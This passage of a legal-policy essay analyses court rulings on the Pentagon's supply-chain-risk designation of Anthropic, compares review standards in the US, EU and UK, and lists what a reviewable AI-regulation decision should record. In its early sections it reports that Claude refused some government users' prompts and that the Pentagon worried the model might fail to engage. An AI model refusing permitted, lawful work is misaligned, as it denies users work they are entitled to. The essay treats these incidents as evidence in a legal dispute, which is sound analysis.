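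The department's case rested on one forecast about the model and another about the company. The judges accepted as reasonable the worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Testers could have checked the forecast about the model by giving the department's version of Claude a few thousand realistic military tasks and counting the refusals, but no test of a model could show whether the company would draw new red lines.

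The department cited past incidents as evidence. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The best-documented episode involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts, and that Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this. The military used a different model, Claude Gov, so the refusals are weak evidence of how often that model would refuse a lawful order.

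The department also relied on a dispute about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court press accounts identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. What Anthropic said about the operation is a question about past conduct. Amodei had said publicly in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations, while the judges found that the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

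### How the majority and the dissent decided the case

Under the 2018 law, the court must overturn an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, outside the agency's powers, reached by the wrong procedure, or without substantial support in the record. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion and rejected all of Anthropic's challenges.

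The main question was what "manipulate" means. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts, like the sabotage and malice the statute mentions alongside the word. Katsas held that a company manipulates its product whenever it deliberately controls how the product works, whatever its motive, and he accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble". On this reading, training Claude to refuse certain requests is manipulation, so he called manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk.

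Under that reading, the department needed to show only that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with the department's use of Claude, and no longer that the company might turn on the government. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

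National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing every use of Claude system by system, which would bring delay and uncertainty. Anthropic complained that the label branded it a threat. The judges doubted that this had done much damage, noting that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. They also thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatising.

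The majority also excused the department's procedural shortcuts. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the judges considered these harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision. That assumption is dangerous for technical evidence. A developer that sees a draft can point out, for example, that the refusals came from a different version of the model, and regulators should learn this before they decide.

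Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, should cover only similar acts, such as deception or subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes could become a national security threat, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith.

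Henderson seems to have the better reading. Nearly every software company controls what its product will do, and National Law Review notes that a supplier able to cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a risk. Katsas has a respectable textual argument, since the law covers "any person" while a related law is limited to an "adversary". But Congress is unlikely to have begun with sabotage if it wanted to reach ordinary product design. If Henderson's view had prevailed, the department would have needed evidence that Anthropic might subvert its own model, and there was very little.

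### A California judge and the same four pages

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had ruled for Anthropic four weeks earlier, under the law that requires an "adversary". The laws' different wording explains much of the difference in result, as the D.C. Circuit said. But Lin was also much more critical of the evidence. She called the record "slim" and found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. The memorandum was written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

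Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI. This concession weakens the forecast about the model. In Washington, by contrast, opacity had counted against the company. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If opacity is a reason to exclude Claude, it is also a reason to exclude every other large language model, including those of the companies that accepted the department's terms.

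The two courts also described Anthropic's control differently. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both statements could be true, because a company that can't switch off a deployed model may still train the next one to refuse. The department's ability to test each new version before installing it would then matter a great deal.

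Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces its explanation that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the department acted only when negotiations collapsed. Motive is a question about the past, so one of them must be wrong, and better forecasting would not help show which.

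On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to grant a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

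Whatever the full court does, AI regulators should be careful about relying on the September ruling, because the judges were reviewing a military customer's choice of supplier. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that when the judges refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they weighed one company's financial loss against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". A civilian agency that bars a model from the whole market could not count on the same deference.

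That April order may have mattered more than the final judgment. Even on an expedited schedule, the court took 200 days from petition to ruling. The 180 days for removing Claude would have run out on 2 September, about three weeks before the judges decided whether the department was entitled to remove it. A 90-day restriction on a model would normally expire long before a final judgment, so the judge who hears the first emergency motion will often make the only ruling that has a practical effect.

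### Should judges rely on an agency's expertise?

Scholars disagree about what should replace *Chevron* when a case depends on technology. In *Expertise as Evidence* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *He on Expertise as Evidence*, 2026), Mingdong He argues that holding an office does not entitle experts to deference from courts. An agency's specialists should have to persuade the judge, as any witness would. He wants technical facts to be presented as tested evidence by people the other side can question, and he wants the parties to be able to obtain the records, which the defendant usually holds in AI cases.

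He also identifies a gap in ordinary review, which is that courts check whether an agency's reasoning was adequate without deciding whether its technical premise was true. In the D.C. Circuit's ruling, for example, the judges decided that the department could reasonably worry about Claude failing in combat, and nobody had to establish how likely that was.

Case counts by He from the first fourteen months after *Loper Bright* show how much the choice of standard could matter. Agencies won 4 of 19 cases (21%) where courts found a statutory term unambiguous and read it themselves, compared with 16 of 18 (89%) where courts found that Congress had left the agency discretion. The samples are small and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 6% to 46% and 65% to 99%), but they don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

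The counts don't prove that the standard caused the results. A judge who already thinks the agency is wrong may be more willing to say a word's meaning is clear, and an agency with a weak legal case will lose under any standard. The counts are still a good reason for drafters of AI laws to state plainly which definitions the regulator may settle.

Sapna Kumar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposes giving appeal courts neutral experts to help with the science. They would be most useful for explaining background, such as how little three successes in ten attempts reveal about a model's true success rate, which few judges could work out alone. One objection is that a court can't confirm in advance that an expert is independent of the field in dispute. This has some force in frontier AI, since so many experienced evaluators have worked for developers. An alternative is to rely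 on a fair process instead of a neutral person. A court could combine the two ideas by appointing an expert, requiring the advice in writing, and letting both sides reply.

Others defend deference where the agency has expertise and has used it. Before either ruling, Tuli (2026) argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that the Anthropic dispute shows why courts must distinguish genuine security judgements from pretexts. The Department of War knows more than any judge about what happens when a weapon fails to fire, but that expertise does not extend to how Anthropic's training affects refusals. A four-page memorandum is weak evidence that anyone in the department had studied the matter.

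He's approach has a practical weakness. Courts normally review an agency's decision on the written record, without hearing witnesses, so it is too late for cross-examination once a case reaches a judge. Developers and outside critics therefore have to test the evidence while the regulator is still deciding. If they have had that chance, and the regulator's specialists ran the tests themselves and answered the criticisms, a court has good reason to defer to the resulting forecast. The court has much less reason to defer if officials only adopted someone else's conclusion.

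### Review in Europe and Britain

Courts in the European Union also interpret the law for themselves but defer more to authorities on complex technical assessments. For those assessments, they check that the authority followed the procedure, got its facts right and made no "manifest error". This review can still be strict. The Commission lost the *Tetra Laval* merger case because its evidence for a forecast was weak.

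In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission refused because its group of experts thought that a European instrument would do as well. The Court of Justice held that the more discretion an authority has, the more the procedure matters. The Commission had to examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the university and give adequate reasons. The Commission lost partly because nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the fields in which the university would use the microscope. A developer would presumably cite this case if the AI Office classified its model on the advice of biologists who had never run a model evaluation.

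Courts review fines more closely. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them, so a developer that challenges a fine risks a larger one.

Oddly, a court can reconsider a €15 million fine from scratch, but can review the technical judgement behind a decision to restrict a developer's best model only for manifest error, even though the restriction could cost the developer far more. There is some logic in this, because a fine punishes past conduct and a restriction depends on a forecast. Because courts review that judgement less closely, the Commission's own procedure before a restriction matters more.

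British courts reach a similar result through different reasoning. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016), a fisherman who trapped salmon in the Severn estuary challenged the severe limits the agency had placed on his catch to protect the salmon of the River Wye. A judge found the agency's scientific reasoning irrational. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that judges should give a regulator extra leeway on scientific, technical and predictive assessments.

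The fisherman still won compensation. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court upheld a finding that the limits had taken away at least 95% of the value of his fishing right, and that making him bear this loss alone was disproportionate. A court can accept a regulator's forecast and still examine closely who pays for acting on it. If a regulator blocked a start-up's only model based on a 10% probability, the start-up might make a similar argument.

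### When there is almost nothing to review

A court can apply any of these standards only if it has a decision to read. The NSA's classified benchmark for "covered frontier models", under Executive Order 14409, would give it very little to read. A developer that disputed the result would first have to show that it was a final decision with legal consequences, because American courts normally review only such decisions. Under a voluntary programme, being "covered" may have no legal consequences. If another agency later refused to buy the model because of the label, the developer could challenge that refusal, and the benchmark would come before a judge indirectly.

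The judge could then read the classified test in private, but the developer might never see it. American law gives companies some protection. After President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site, the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. That right would be of limited use to a developer if all the important evidence were classified.

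A judge reviewing a classified hacking test alone would also struggle to notice that its harness is broken. Kumar's proposal looks most attractive here, because an expert with a security clearance could rerun the test, check it against tasks the model is known to solve, and tell the judge whether the score is valid.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, through a letter that it did not publish. The controls shut the models down for 19 days. Without the letter, outsiders cannot tell whether officials thought the models had crossed some threshold, expected a foreign government to misuse them, or objected to something else. Those reasons would call for different evidence, and a court would review them differently.

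A court might not have reviewed the department's reasons at all. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the general statute that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency action. If the department relied on that law, as it presumably did, Anthropic could have argued that the letter violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers, but not simply that the department's reasons were bad. In any case, 19 days is less than a tenth of the time the D.C. Circuit took to issue its expedited ruling on Claude.

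Some secrecy is justified, because a letter explaining exactly how a model helps with a cyberattack would help attackers. But the department could have published the legal basis, the kind of risk, the models covered and the date of its next review without revealing anything useful to them.

### What a reviewable decision must record

In October, 17 former national security officials urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Anthropic case. They argued that a proper determination identifies a specific threat, assesses the possible consequences, considers alternatives and documents the reasoning before the agency acts, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They noted that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it. For a capability threshold, the record needs more technical detail:

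- the wording of the threshold, the reading that the regulator adopted, and whether another plausible reading would have changed the result
- the exact version of the model, the harness, the prompts and the computing budget
- every run, including failures, faulty runs and any that the regulator left out of the score, with the reason
- each disputed fact, the evidence on both sides, and how sure the regulator is
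- the steps from the test results to the claimed ability, with the strongest result pointing the other way
- the forecast as a probability, with a period, the assumptions behind it and the evidence that would change it
- the probability at which the regulator acts, and the costs it used to set that figure
- the less burdensome measures it considered, including any the developer proposed, and why they were not enough
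- the developer's reply to a draft, and the regulator's answer to each serious point
- the people who did the technical work, their qualifications and their ties to any developer
- a description of any secret evidence, and whether the decision would stand without it
- the date when the decision expires, and the tests that could end it sooner.

A regulator that has done its work properly will already have most of this in some form. The forecast and the cutoff are most likely to be missing, because officials may prefer to write "significant risk" rather than give a number that someone can later hold against them. That phrase leaves the developer with nothing specific to respond to, and a judge who can't see how the regulator weighed the danger has little to check.

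In an emergency, the regulator may have only an evening to decide. Before it acts, it should write down the threshold, the main test result, the feared harm and a rough probability. It should complete the record within, say, two weeks, and the restriction should lapse if the regulator misses that deadline. The regulator should date any evidence that arrives later, so that a court can distinguish what the regulator knew when it acted from what it learned afterwards.
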